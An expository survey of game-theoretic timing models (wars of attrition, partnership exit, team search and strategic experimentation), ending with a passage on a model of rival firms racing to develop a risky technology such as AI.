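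Maynard Smith proposed that the animals toss a coin and the loser retreat. In the game with two equal prizes of 10, the loser is willing to leave if the coin determines which of the two asymmetric equilibria they play, because the loser then expects the winner to stay, and the winner stays because they expect the loser to leave. Before the toss, each can expect 5 instead of 0. But both players have to see the coin and agree on what it means. The wasteful equilibrium also still exists, so the planner's timing is only one of several equilibrium outcomes.

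Without a coin or some other convention, the players first have to settle who leaves. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) treats this as a general problem with pure equilibria and uses mixed strategies to solve it. In our example, the players lose the whole value of the prize under that solution.

The wasteful equilibrium may be less robust than it looks, though. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that it disappears if the players' payoffs while they stay vary randomly and their payoffs from leaving differ. Every Markov perfect equilibrium of their model is then in pure strategies, however small the randomness and the difference. If either is missing, mixed equilibria also exist.

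### Threats that nobody would carry out

History-dependent strategies might be useful in wars of attrition with random payoffs, since a late exit leaves the other players able to act. They do make equilibria easier to find, but often by relying on threats that are not credible. Hamadène and Zhang (2010) construct Nash equilibria under general conditions, using strategies that depend on the past path of the state. In *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition*, Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2024) point out that the resulting equilibrium is typically not subgame-perfect, because some player has to make such a threat.

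In one example, the state moves randomly between 0 and 1, with no tendency to rise or fall, and eventually settles at one of the ends, where the payoffs are zero. Each player would rather the other stopped. Player 1's payoff from stopping is highest when the state is at 1/2 and negative outside the middle third. If player 1 never stops, player 2's best plan is to stop as soon as the state is at or below 1/3, or at or above 2/3.

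The difficulty is that player 1 does want to stop at 1/2. If the state falls to 1/3 and player 2 expects player 1 to stop when it returns to 1/2, player 2 would rather wait than stop. Player 1's strategy in the construction therefore depends on where the state has been. Player 1 stops at 1/2 only if the state has not yet reached player 2's stopping region. If it has, and player 2 did not stop there, player 1 never stops. Player 2 then has no reason to wait, and stops at 1/3.

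If player 2 stays anyway and the state returns to 1/2, player 1 can carry out the threat only by letting the state move until it reaches 1/3 or 2/3 again, where player 2 is due to stop. But player 1 gets more by stopping immediately at 1/2. Player 1 would therefore abandon the threat, even though player 1 can still act and carrying out the threat would hurt player 2.

Riedel and Steg define subgames in a way that reveals this failure. In continuous time, the state first reaches 1/3 at a random moment, which a list of plans for fixed dates does not cover properly. They therefore let a subgame begin at any such moment, so the players' plans have to be best replies when the state reaches 1/3 and player 2 doesn't stop.

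Décamps and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a Markov perfect equilibrium if the players can randomise. Their example has no pure Markov perfect equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium they calculate, player 1 stops with some probability whenever the state passes through 1/2, and player 2 waits until the state has fallen to a point between 1/4 and 1/3, or has risen to the corresponding point on the other side. Player 2 thus stays longer than it would have under the empty threat. This mixed equilibrium exists although the players are not identical, so Georgiadis and colleagues' finding that there are no mixed equilibria does not extend to every war of attrition with random payoffs.

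If nobody has stopped yet, the rest of the game is the same as a new game that starts from the current state. A pair of Markov strategies that is an equilibrium from every starting state is therefore also an equilibrium in every subgame, so it involves no empty threats. Christensen, Lindensjö and Neumann (2023) make this argument for two players in *Markovian randomized equilibria for general Markovian Dynkin games in discrete time*.

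History-dependent threats against late exits may still be credible, because Décamps and colleagues criticise only one method of constructing equilibria. Credible threats are easier to find when payoffs depend only on time. Laraki and colleagues proved that every two-player war of attrition of this kind, with discounting, has an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

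### What a punishment requires

Leaving too early or staying too long can be punished only if someone can still act afterward, the action affects the deviator's payoff, and taking it is a best reply when the time comes. The punishment must also outweigh the gain from deviating.

If a game ends at the first exit, an early exit fails the first condition. Even if the game continues, an early exit may be impossible to punish. In *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Exit Games with Singular Belief Dynamics*, the surviving firm becomes a monopolist and still has to decide when to close. The firm that left has already received a one-off payment, and its total payoff does not depend on when the survivor closes, so the second condition fails. The inequality between leaving and waiting then applies as it did to the pot.

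The others can usually still affect the payoff of a player who stays too long, so the first two conditions tend to hold and whether punishment works depends on the third. Anna meets the third condition by staying, and player 2 in Shmaya and Solan's game comes within a small error of meeting it, but the threat never to stop at 1/2 does not meet it. Punishing an early exit also depends on the third condition if the leaver still depends on those who remain. In Xu's partnerships, for example, the others could hurt a leaver by quitting but might hurt themselves too.

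## What can a remaining partner credibly do to the one who left?

In Xu's partnerships, a partner who leaves keeps benefiting until the project ends. Xu mentions founders who stop investing in a startup but still hold shares, and countries that leave an environmental agreement while the others go on cutting emissions. With two partners, the one who stays can punish the one who left only by closing the project.

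### The partnership

The project's profitability X follows a geometric Brownian motion, dX/X = μdt + σdZ, so its percentage changes don't depend on past ones and have an average of μ and a variance of σ² per year. While both partners stay, each receives X a year and pays a cost c. Either can leave for good at any time. If he leaves and she stays, he receives αX and pays nothing, while she receives βX and pays κc. Once both have left, neither gets anything. Both partners see X and each other's exits, and they discount the future at a rate r greater than μ.

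Xu assumes that α + β is at most 2 and κ is at least 2, so one contributor never brings in more revenue or runs the project at a lower total cost than two. A lone exit therefore always reduces the sum of the payoffs, and a planner would have the partners leave together. Xu also assumes that α is less than β, so a leaver receives less revenue than the partner who stays. If both try to leave at the same moment, a coin flip decides who goes first, and the other can then reconsider.

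Suppose r = 0.1, μ = 0, σ² = 0.1, c = 1, α = 0.6, β = 4/3 and κ = 2. At a profitability of 1.2, each partner earns 0.2 a year while both stay. If he leaves, he receives 0.72 a year and she loses 0.4 a year.

### When she closes the project

She may want to continue at a loss, because profitability could recover and she can still close later. To find her best plan, we need the value today of one unit of money that is due when profitability first falls from x to some lower level y. This value is (x/y)^γ, where

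γ = [σ² − 2μ − √((σ² − 2μ)² + 8rσ²)] / (2σ²).

In the example γ is −1, so the unit is worth y/x.

If she never closed, the project would be worth 13.33x − 20 to her, which is her revenue of 4x/3 a year minus her cost of 2 a year, both divided by the discount rate. By closing at y she avoids everything that would have followed, which at that point is worth 13.33y − 20. Closing at y is therefore worth

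13.33x − 20 + (y/x)(20 − 13.33y)

to her today. The best y is the one that maximises y(20 − 13.33y), which is 0.75. It doesn't depend on x, so she has no reason to change her plan as profitability moves.

Xu derives the general threshold from a differential equation, with the condition that both her value and its slope are zero at the point where she closes:

x* = [(r − μ)γ / (r(γ − 1))] · λc, where λ = κ/β.

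The ratio λ measures how much the partners rely on each other. The harder it is to run the project alone, the earlier she closes. While profitability is above x*, the project is worth

S(x) = βx/(r − μ) − κc/r + [κc/(r(1 − γ))] · (x/x*)^γ

to her, and the leaver's remaining benefit is worth

F(x) = [α/(r − μ)] · [x − x*(x/x*)^γ].

S and F are both zero at or below x*. The first term of F is what he would receive if the project ran forever, and the second is what he loses when she closes it. In the example, S(x) = 13.33x − 20 + 7.5/x and F(x) = 6x − 3.375/x.

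The planner's problem has the same form, with a revenue of x and a cost of 1 for each partner. The planner would have both leave when profitability falls to 0.5. Until then, each partner's value is V(x) = 10x − 10 + 2.5/x.

| Profitability | The one who leaves | The one who stays | Each, if both stay until 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 1.78 |
| 1.2 | 4.39 | 2.25 | 4.08 |
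| 1.5 | 6.75 | 5.00 | 6.67 |
| 2.0 | 10.31 | 10.42 | 11.25 |

### An empty threat

At a profitability of 1.2, a partner gets 4.39 by leaving and 4.08 if both stay until the joint optimum. If the remaining partner closed the project as soon as he left, he would get nothing, so he would rather stay. But her threat to close it is not credible, because she would lose the 2.25 that the project is still worth to her, even though she would be running it at a loss at that point.

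A much milder threat would be enough to keep him. If she closed at 0.8 instead of 0.75, leaving at 1.2 would pay him only 4.00, and he would not gain by leaving at any other level of profitability either. Closing at 0.8 would lose her just 0.04, a small loss if it kept the partnership together, but by then he has already left. She therefore continues down to 0.75, and he can predict this. The threat would work in an approximate equilibrium that ignores gains as small as 0.04, like the threat in Shmaya and Solan's game, but it fails in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

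### Why remembering the exit does not help

Punishment in a repeated game requires more than one equilibrium after a deviation, so that the players can move to one that is worse for the deviator. After one player leaves a two-person partnership, only the other still has decisions to make, and her problem has a single solution. Her future revenue and costs do not depend on whether he promised to stay or when he broke that promise, so any strategy that has her close earlier to punish him requires her to act against her own interest.

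The leaver's payoff F is therefore fixed, and the partners are in the same position as players in a game that ends at the first exit. For both to stay when profitability is 1.2, each must expect at least 4.39, or 8.78 together, but together they can get at most 8.17. The same problem arises at every profitability between about 0.94 and 1.56. Within that range, no strategy can make both partners stay, even if it depends on past play.

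Xu proves that, for any parameter values that satisfy the assumptions, one Markov perfect equilibrium in pure strategies is better for the partners than all the others. Xu also shows that this equilibrium is the unique Pareto-optimal subgame-perfect equilibrium, if we treat equilibria with the same exit times as one and ignore what happens at single points such as the threshold itself. The partners cannot do better by using history-dependent or randomised strategies.

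The proof considers the time before and after the first exit separately. After the first exit, the remaining partner's best plan depends only on current profitability. Before it, the partners can react only to past movements in profitability, and these don't affect future payoffs once current profitability is known. In a 2023 version of the paper, Xu describes an equilibrium with such a reaction. The partners cooperate unless profitability started at one particular level, in which case they play a worse equilibrium, although they would do better to cooperate wherever profitability started. Random exits add further equilibria, but Xu shows that none of them gives either partner a higher payoff.

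The result relies on there being just two partners, with the same payoffs and full information, and on exits being final. It also says only that memory can't improve on the best Markov equilibrium, which may or may not follow the planner's timing. The planner's timing is an equilibrium outcome if and only if λ is at least

λ* = [(1 − (1 − α)^γ) / (αγ)]^(1/(1 − γ)).

In the example, λ is 1.5, just below the λ* of about 1.58 needed to sustain cooperation. If running the project alone cost 2.2 a year instead of 2, λ would be 1.65. The remaining partner would then close at 0.825 without having to threaten anything, and neither partner would leave before 0.5. A partner therefore deters exit better when running the project alone would cost her more. Xu also finds that cooperation is easier to sustain when profitability is more volatile or the partners are more patient, and harder when profitability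 is expected to grow faster.

Even when λ is high enough to make the planner's timing an equilibrium, there is always another equilibrium in which both partners try to leave first. Xu sets it aside, arguing that partners who can talk to each other would agree to switch to the planner's timing, which is better for them.

### The race to leave

The partners in the example have no such choice. Between 0.75 and about 1.98, the one who leaves gets more than the one who stays, so each wants to leave first. At 1.2 both try to leave and the coin decides. Each gets 3.32 on average, compared with 4.08 if they stayed together.

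The race also begins at levels of profitability where leaving would not otherwise be worthwhile. At 0.9, a partner would get 1.78 if both stayed until the joint optimum and 1.65 by leaving. But both know that they can't stay together once profitability rises to 0.94, where each has an even chance of being left behind. Each therefore does better to leave just before that point, and better still to leave just before the other does. Xu shows that this reasoning extends to the whole range in which leaving first is an advantage. Above 1.98 both partners stay, because the leaver would give up too much revenue.

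### The curse of profitability

When a project becomes more profitable, the remaining partner becomes more willing to run it alone, which makes leaving more attractive. Xu found that this effect can outweigh the extra earnings and leave both partners worse off, which he calls the curse of profitability.

Suppose a partner who leaves keeps 96% of the revenue (α = 0.96), the remaining partner's revenue doesn't change (β = 1), but running the project alone costs her four times as much (κ = 4), with everything else as before. A lone partner would now close the project when profitability falls to 2. Below 2, leaving ends the project at once, so neither partner can free-ride and they work together until profitability falls to about 0.73. Above 2, a lone partner would continue, so both try to leave first.

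By Xu's formulas, each partner can expect 0.57 at a profitability of 1.5, but only 0.37 at 1.8 and nothing at 2. At 2, profitability is about to rise slightly above the threshold, where one partner will leave, and then almost immediately fall back to 2, where the other will close the project. If they could stay together until the joint optimum, each could expect 11.25 at that point. Payoffs recover above 2, and at 2.1 each partner can already expect more than at 1.5.

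The curse arises in the best equilibrium only if free-riding is attractive enough and the partners' reliance on each other is moderate. With γ = −1, as in both examples, α must be above 0.75 and λ must be between 2 and λ*, which is 5 in the second example. If λ is above λ*, the partners can cooperate at every level of profitability. If λ is below 2, a lone partner closes only when two partners would also lose money, so there is no profitable range in which the fear of closure keeps them together. The first example has no curse for this reason, since the lone partner closes at 0.75, where two partners would each receive 0.75 and pay 1.

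In the 2023 version, Xu suggests that the curse might explain why cartels find it harder to collude when demand is high. Rotemberg and Saloner gave another explanation in 1986, arguing that a firm gains more from cheating on a cartel then.

### Three or more partners

With three or more partners, those who remain after one leaves still play a game with each other, and that game may have several equilibria. If it does, the uniqueness argument no longer applies.

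Xu first assumes that the partners who remain after an exit always play the equilibrium that is best for them. Whether a group can stay together then depends on how many further exits the first one would trigger. In one of Xu's examples, the partners share a fixed total cost equally, and a partner is deterred from leaving only if the exit would eventually raise the cost per person to at least 2.2 times its original level. Two partners can't stay together, because the cost only doubles when one leaves. Three can, because if one left, a second would follow, and the last partner would face three times the original cost and close the project early. Four can't, because if one left, the other three would stay together. Their cost per person would rise by only a third, so they would keep the project going, which would benefit the leaver.

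The next group sizes that can cooperate are 7 and 16. A group of six would shrink to three, and the three would then stay together. The ability to cooperate therefore doesn't simply fall as a group grows. A stable smaller group makes a larger one harder to hold together, because a member who leaves can rely on the smaller group to stay together.

The survivors could also play a worse equilibrium. After the first exit, each of them might try to leave whenever profitability is below a certain level, because they expect the others to do the same. The project soon has only one contributor, or closes altogether. Xu shows that with this threat, every group of at least three in the example can follow the planner's timing. The threat is credible in the sense of subgame perfection, since a survivor who expects the others to try to leave does best by trying to leave too.

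The partners don't need a long memory to carry out this punishment. The number of remaining partners is part of the state, so under a Markov strategy they can cooperate while there are six of them and leave once there are five. This is enough because the planner wants everyone to leave together, so any lone exit is a deviation. The partners would need to remember more if the plan included some lone exits but not others, as with the workshop partners who would forgive a departure in June but not in March.

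Another weakness of the threat is that carrying it out hurts the survivors too. If one of four partners leaves, the remaining three would all gain by agreeing to cooperate after all, and a leaver who expects this won't fear the punishment. Xu treats such renegotiation as the normal case, which seems reasonable for founders or cartel members who are in regular contact. He also cites a 2018 study of cartels by Hellwig and Hüschelrath, in which one firm's exit usually led to others until a smaller cartel became stable. That pattern is more consistent with survivors regrouping than with survivors giving up the whole cartel to punish a leaver.

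Xu reports in the published paper that the curse of profitability can also occur with more than two players. He gives sufficient conditions for it in an online appendix, and an algorithm for finding equilibria that are Pareto-optimal at each stage. Selecting these equilibria excludes punishments that depend on the survivors playing badly.

### If the leaver can come back

Suppose a partner who has left can pay a fee to return, provided the remaining partner has not closed the project. Xu finds that in the best equilibrium with a race to leave, he returns only when profitability is very high. The remaining partner closes the project at a lower profitability than she would if he could never return, because he might one day share the cost again. The option to return can therefore weaken her only punishment, which is to close the project. The curse of profitability remains if the fee is large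 enough.

If returning is free, the partners are no longer in a stopping game, and history-dependent strategies become effective again. Xu shows that a grim trigger then achieves the best joint outcome. Suppose α is 0.6, a lone contributor's cost is doubled and her revenue is unchanged. The partners should both contribute whenever profitability is at least 1. If one stops too early, they switch permanently to a plan in which neither contributes below 2, and the deviator contributes alone between 2 and 2.5 while the other free-rides. The threat is credible because each part of this plan is an equilibrium at that moment. The deviator gains almost nothing before the other reacts and is worse off afterwards.

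The remaining partner couldn't impose this on someone who had left for good, because she couldn't make him work. Xu assumes Markov strategies when there is a fee for returning, which leaves open how high the fee can be before a trigger strategy stops working. A small fee might not matter much, but a partner facing a large one may prefer to stay away and accept whatever the other does.

### When leaving is the punishment

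Xu contrasts his model with voluntary partnership games, in which players repeatedly face a prisoner's dilemma and can end the relationship. In those games, a player leaves to punish a partner who has cheated.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose a player who is cheated leaves, and both players then get an outside payoff v in every later round. Cooperation is an equilibrium outcome if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − v). With v = 1 the threshold is one half, as it was for grim trigger. With v = 2 it rises to two thirds. With v = 3 no δ below 1 is high enough, because a cheater who can immediately find an equally good partner loses nothing. The threat to leave is credible when v is at least 1, since a player who expects to be cheated from now on can get at most 1 a round by staying.

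McAdams makes a similar comparison in *Performance and Turnover in a Stochastic Partnership*, where the value of the relationship changes over time. In this model, two players can sustain effort if their joint payoff from continuing exceeds their joint payoff after separating plus their combined gain from shirking. They may have to promise each other a bonus for staying, and the promise is credible because neither offers more than the relationship is worth to them.

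A remaining partner who closes the project in Xu's model punishes the one who left by leaving too, as a cheated player does in a voluntary partnership. But the cheated player leaves a relationship that has become worse than the alternative, while Xu's remaining partner would have to give up a project that is still worth 2.25 to her.

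## Can a search team be kept together as long as a planner would want?

A partner who leaves Xu's project still benefits from it, so the others can affect the leaver's payoff. Members of a research team often can't, because a member who leaves keeps what the team has found so far and gets no share of later finds. In 1993, for example, American carmakers and government agencies formed a partnership to develop more efficient cars. When it dissolved in 2001, each carmaker used the joint results in its own models. *Collective Progress* (Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv, 2022; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2023) uses this example to introduce a model of teams that search together and break up.

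### When a member leaves

The team works through possible designs in a fixed order. Neighbouring designs have similar values, so the value X of the current design follows a Brownian path. It is as likely to rise as to fall, and its change over a month has variance σ̂², where σ̂ is the team's speed. Members can always go back to the best design so far, whose value is M. A member who leaves receives M, pays no further search costs, gets nothing from later discoveries and can't return. The players do not discount the future.

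The drawdown, M − X, is how far the current result has fallen below the best one. A large drawdown discourages the team, because its next designs will resemble the current one and its results must improve a lot to beat its record.

Suppose a member pays c a month and leaves when the drawdown first reaches d. If the search starts at zero, the best find is worth d on average and the search takes d²/σ̂² months on average. Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2022), in *Supplementary Material for “Collective Progress”*, use the resulting payoff,

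d − cd²/σ̂²,

which is largest at

d = σ̂²/(2c).

This is the member's drawdown limit. It doesn't change when the team sets a new record, because adding the same amount to M and X adds that amount to the member's payoff whatever she does next.

Suppose Maria and Jonas search together at a fixed speed of 6, to which each contributes 3, so the variance is 36 a month. Maria pays 3 a month and Jonas pays 1. Maria would like to search together until the drawdown reaches 36/6 = 6, and Jonas until it reaches 18. Maria therefore leaves first, after one month on average.

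### Exit waves

When Maria leaves, the speed drops to 3 and the variance to 9. Jonas's limit when he searches alone is 9/2 = 4.5, but the drawdown is already 6, so he leaves at the same moment. Cetemen and colleagues call such joint departures exit waves. They occur even when members have different costs, because one departure slows the search and can make it unattractive for the others.

If Jonas paid only 0.5 a month, his limit when searching alone would be 9, and he would carry on without Maria. In larger teams, three members may leave in a first wave and two more in a later one. The costs and speeds determine who leaves in each wave, though its timing is random. The members' limits don't depend on past results, so a lucky or unlucky search cannot change their order.

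### What the planner would change

Suppose the planner has n members leave at the same time. Let C be the team's total monthly cost before they leave, and let C′ and σ̂′ be the total cost and the speed of those who carry on. Cetemen and colleagues show that the planner's limit is

D = n / [2(C/σ̂² − C′/σ̂′²)].

If everyone leaves together, the second term drops out, and D is σ̂² divided by twice the average cost. Maria's and Jonas's costs average 2, so the planner would keep them together until the drawdown reaches 36/4 = 9. The search would then last 2.25 months on average instead of one. Maria's expected payoff would fall from 3 to 2.25, but Jonas's would rise from 5 to 6.75.

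The planner may also want different exit waves. If Jonas paid only 0.5 a month, Maria would leave at 6 and Jonas at 9, but the planner would have both stay until about 10.3.

In the full model, members also choose how fast to search. Each member minimises their own cost per unit of variance, c/σ̂², while the planner minimises the team's cost, C/σ̂². A member who speeds up helps everyone, so members search too slowly in equilibrium. Cetemen and colleagues prove this for members who can substitute for each other and whose costs rise steeply enough with speed. Under the same conditions, the planner's limit for a team is never below the equilibrium limit. After a member leaves, those who remain each search faster in equilibrium because they can rely less on others, but the planner would slow them down because fewer people benefit from their effort.

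The supplement works out a case with three members whose costs rise exponentially with speed. Suppose the first member's cost at any speed is twice that of each of the others. In the equilibrium where all active members search equally fast, she leaves at a drawdown of 0.11, and the other two leave together at 0.16. The planner would have the team search three times as fast and stay together until the drawdown reaches 0.43.

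### Which of the two problems threats can solve

These equilibria are in Markov strategies, which depend only on the current result, the record and the members still searching. In a closing discussion, Cetemen and colleagues consider history-dependent strategies and conclude that, in general, these can't achieve the planner's solution either. They argue this for two members with a fixed speed. As long as the second member keeps searching, the first has a single best limit at which to leave. The second can't punish her for leaving at that limit and can't foresee that she will.

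Suppose Maria and Jonas have agreed to search until the drawdown reaches 9, and it is now 6. Maria gets M if she leaves now. If she stays, she has to pay for more search, with only a one-in-three chance that the team gets back to its record before the drawdown reaches 9, so staying lowers her expected payoff by 0.75. Jonas would gain 1.75 if she stayed, but nothing he does after her exit changes her payoff. She therefore does better by leaving, as in the example of the pot that grew too slowly, and the planner's timing is not even a Nash equilibrium outcome.

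Slow search is easier to punish than an early exit, because a member who slows down is still in the team and depends on its progress. Cetemen and colleagues note that the other members can respond by slowing down too, but leave a full analysis of non-Markovian equilibria to future work. We can extend the example to see how a threat might help.

Suppose Jonas can search faster, which raises the team's variance from 36 to 54 a month and his cost from 1 to 2. He won't do so with Markov strategies, because his cost per unit of variance would rise from 1/36 to 1/27. But if Maria sees his speed and can react at once, she can threaten that as soon as he slows down, she will go back to the old arrangement, in which she leaves at 6. The threat is credible because the old arrangement is an equilibrium. While Jonas searches faster, Maria's own best limit is 54/6 = 9.

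| Arrangement | Variance per month | Both leave at | Maria | Jonas | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markov equilibrium | 36 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Threat against slow search | 54 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Planner | 54 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

The threat raises the search speed to the planner's level, and because a faster search is more rewarding, Maria also stays longer. But she still leaves before 10.8, and Jonas can't punish her for it. In this example, most of the loss came from slow search, so most of it can be recovered.

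An earlier version of the paper, by Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2021), contains the argument about early exits but doesn't mention punishing slow search. Its introduction says that non-Markovian equilibria do not eliminate "some of the inefficiencies", whereas the 2022 introduction drops "some of". The older wording is more accurate, since threats may well correct slow search.

Once members search at the right speed, how much of the exit problem remains depends on how they share the costs. If the planner wants everyone to leave together, the planner's limit depends on the average cost, while each member's limit depends on her own. Only members whose costs are above average at the planner's speeds want to leave early. In the supplement's three-member case, nobody does, because the planner has the two members with lower costs search faster, up to the point where all three incur the same cost.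 If threats could hold them to these speeds, the first member would be willing to stay until 0.43, although she leaves at 0.11 in the Markov equilibrium. Identical members would not leave early at the planner's speeds either.

### When a final exit helps

Irreversible exits can even make it easier to keep a search going. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) studies two identical players who each choose when to switch from a risky option to a safe one. The model resembles the oil companies' search, except that the switch is irreversible.

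In the oil example, the old field is worth 10 in total and a good new site is worth 20. A company's first find is worth 40, because the company gets 20 at once and learns that the site is good, which is worth another 20. Now suppose that a company can never return to the new site once it goes back to its old field, and that both companies see all finds.

A company drilling alone still stops when its belief p that the site is good falls to 1/3. Its chance of a find in a year is 0.1p, and a find is worth 30 more than the old field, so at p = 1/3 the expected gain just covers the lost income of 1. If the other company is also drilling, it has the same chance of making the first find. That find would show that the site is good, making the site worth 10 more than the old field to a company that is still there. With a partner, it therefore pays to continue until 0.1p × (30 + 10) = 1, at a belief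 of 1/4.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a game of pure coordination. When the belief is below 1/3, each company is willing to drill only as long as the other does. If both start with a belief of 1/2 and find nothing, they can leave together at any date between about 3.5 years, when the belief reaches 1/3, and 5.5 years, when it reaches 1/4. Every such date is an equilibrium, and later dates are better for both companies.

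In the latest equilibrium, the companies stop when a planner would want them to. No plan can give a company more than it could get if the other never left, and each gets exactly that when both stay until 1/4. With free switching, no equilibrium kept the companies drilling below 1/3 when periods were short. A company could stop drilling, wait for the other to make a find and then come back. When leaving is final, a company that leaves can't be punished, but it also can't use the other's finds, which removes the main reason to leave early.

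This works because the companies are identical. Maria also loses access to later discoveries, but she leaves early because she pays more than Jonas. Even identical companies may fail to coordinate on the latest date, so the planner's timing is not the only equilibrium outcome. At their original speed, Maria and Jonas could likewise both leave at any drawdown between 4.5 and 6, since neither would continue alone. Cetemen and colleagues rule out such equilibria by excluding weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

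Rosenberg and colleagues also consider sites that are less likely to be good if the other company's site is good. A find by the other company is then bad news about a company's own site, so the prospect of one is no reason to stay. In every equilibrium, both companies leave when their belief reaches the lone player's cutoff. This is the planner's timing, by the same reasoning as before, so the game fully implements it. The result is for Nash equilibrium because the strategies in this model don't specify what a player does after missing their exit date.

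### When the players see only each other's exits

Suppose the companies are drilling at the same site again, but each sees only whether the other is still there. A company that stays may have made a find, so its staying is mildly good news and its exit is bad news.

In the only symmetric equilibrium, neither company leaves until it has drilled for 6.9 years without a find. Until then, each learns nothing from the other, because both stay in any case. Afterwards, companies without a find leave at random dates, at a rate that in this example starts at 20% a year and gradually falls towards 10%. At these rates, the good news from seeing the other company stay exactly offsets the bad news from finding nothing, so the belief remains at 1/3. Once one company leaves, the other also leaves if it has found nothing.

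Rosenberg and colleagues' formulas imply the values in the table for the oil example. Each value is what a company can expect from the game at the start, compared with 10 for staying at the old field.

| What the companies see | When they leave without a find | Value to each company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, one company drills alone | After 6.9 years | 11.25 |
| Finds and exits, earliest equilibrium | After 3.5 years | 11.77 |
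| Finds and exits, latest equilibrium | After 5.5 years | 11.92 |
| Exits only, symmetric equilibrium | At random after 6.9 years | 11.25 |
| Exits only, one company decides first | After 6.9 years | 11.25 and 11.88 |

The companies drill for longer than the planner would want with public results, yet in the symmetric equilibrium each gets only what it could get alone. In the last row, one company plans to leave after 6.9 years and the other waits to see whether it does. If the first stays, the second concludes that the site is good. The first gains nothing and the second gains 0.63. Other asymmetric equilibria can exist in which the players take turns deciding, but in all of them a player leaves only at the lone player's cutoff.

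In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) also find that keeping results private never reduces the amount of experimentation in equilibrium. In pure equilibria of their game, players never experiment much less than a planner would choose, and they may experiment more.

An exit that others observe can also cause a wave of exits, because it reveals that the leaver has had no success. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007), in *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, had earlier studied irreversible exits with private results in a model where time is divided into periods. They proved that players use cutoff strategies in every equilibrium, and that the cutoffs can change between periods. Jonas, by contrast, learns nothing new about the designs when Maria leaves. He follows her because he would search at half the speed without her.

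## How far do rivals carry a dangerous technology when stopping is final, and when it is not?

In most of the search games, the planner wanted the players to stay longer than they did. When staying puts everyone at risk, the planner wants them to stop sooner, and a player breaks an agreement by continuing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of two AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both said they would favour a slowdown if their competitors joined in. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask what makes such an agreement difficult when a firm that stops cannot restart.

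### The race

Two firms start with the same technology, and each improves its own by one unit a year until it stops. A firm's yearly profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and the firm keeps earning after it stops. Development may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. While either firm is still developing, the risk per year, λ(x), depends only on the frontier x, the technology of the more advanced firm, and never falls as the frontier advances. The risk disappears only once both firms have stopped, so a firm that stops alone is still exposed to the risk its rival creates. We can think of the disaster as happening when the frontier reaches some unknown level of technology.

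Suppose the rival has stopped at technology y and the remaining firm has reached x. If the firm goes on, it raises all its future profits at a proportional rate m(x, y), but risks losing all of them at rate λ(x). It should therefore stop as soon as

m(x, y) ≤ λ(x).

The discount rate does not matter here because the gain and the loss are both proportions of the same future profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never makes m smaller. They also assume that m − λ falls steadily as a firm that is level or ahead advances, so there is only one best time to stop.

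Two stopping points follow from this condition. The monopolist's point is the first x at which m(x, 0) ≤ λ(x), where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The frozen-rival point is the first x at which m(x, x) ≤ λ(x), where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed, too optimistically, that the rival would advance no further. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the final frontier lies between these two points.

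### Why no equilibrium leaves this range

To prove the upper bound, suppose the frontier has reached the frozen-rival point, C, without a disaster. If one firm has already stopped at or below C, the other gains less from continuing than it would against a rival at C, so it stops at once. If both are still active, each knows that if it stops, the other will stop immediately. Stopping at C therefore gives a firm the profit it earns when the two are level, with no further risk.

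A firm at C gets less from carrying on than from stopping. At best, its rival stays at C and the danger ends when the firm itself stops. Even then, the firm faces the frozen-rival problem, whose solution at C is to stop immediately. So neither firm goes past C, and the same reasoning works with more than two firms.

For the lower bound, suppose development ends before the monopolist's point. If the firms stop at different dates, the last one stops while m is still greater than λ, so it would gain by going on. If they stop together, either firm would do better by continuing alone. Randomising does not change this. If both firms stop at the same date with positive probability, either can wait a moment longer and continue if the other has stopped. The gain if the other has stopped is substantial, and the loss otherwise shrinks to zero as the wait gets shorter.

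The proof applies to history-dependent strategies as well as to Markov ones. Players have little history to use before the first exit, and afterwards the remaining player has a single best plan, as the remaining partner does in Xu's model.

The upper bound depends on threats being credible. If each firm threatened to race forever whatever the other did, perpetual racing would be a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind without reducing the danger. But this threat is not credible, because past C a firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop too.

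### A contest for market share

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the bounds with a contest in which a firm at x with a rival at y earns

π(x, y) = e^(βx) · e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy))

a year. The first factor is the size of the prize and the second is the firm's share of it. The rate at which progress raises profits, m, is then β plus γ times the rival's share, because a firm gains faster from the rival when the rival still has a lot to lose. The risk is λ(x) = λ₀e^(κx). Let β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, with a discount rate of 0.1.

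The two firms' profits add up to a weighted average of their prizes. The sum can't exceed the leader's prize, and it equals that prize if the firms are level, so a planner keeps them level. One firm's gain in market share is the other's loss, so the planner considers only the growth of the prize and stops both firms when 0.3 = 0.2e^(0.4x), at x = 2.5 ln 1.5, or about 1.01.

A firm level with its rival also counts the share it could win. The frozen-rival point therefore solves 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2e^(0.4x), which gives x = 2.5 ln 4 ≈ 3.47. The monopolist's point solves 0.3 + 1/(e^x + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4x), which gives x ≈ 1.91.

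| Where development ends | Technology | Chance of disaster before then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's timing | 1.01 | 22% |
| Monopolist's point | 1.91 | 44% |
| Frozen-rival point | 3.47 | 78% |

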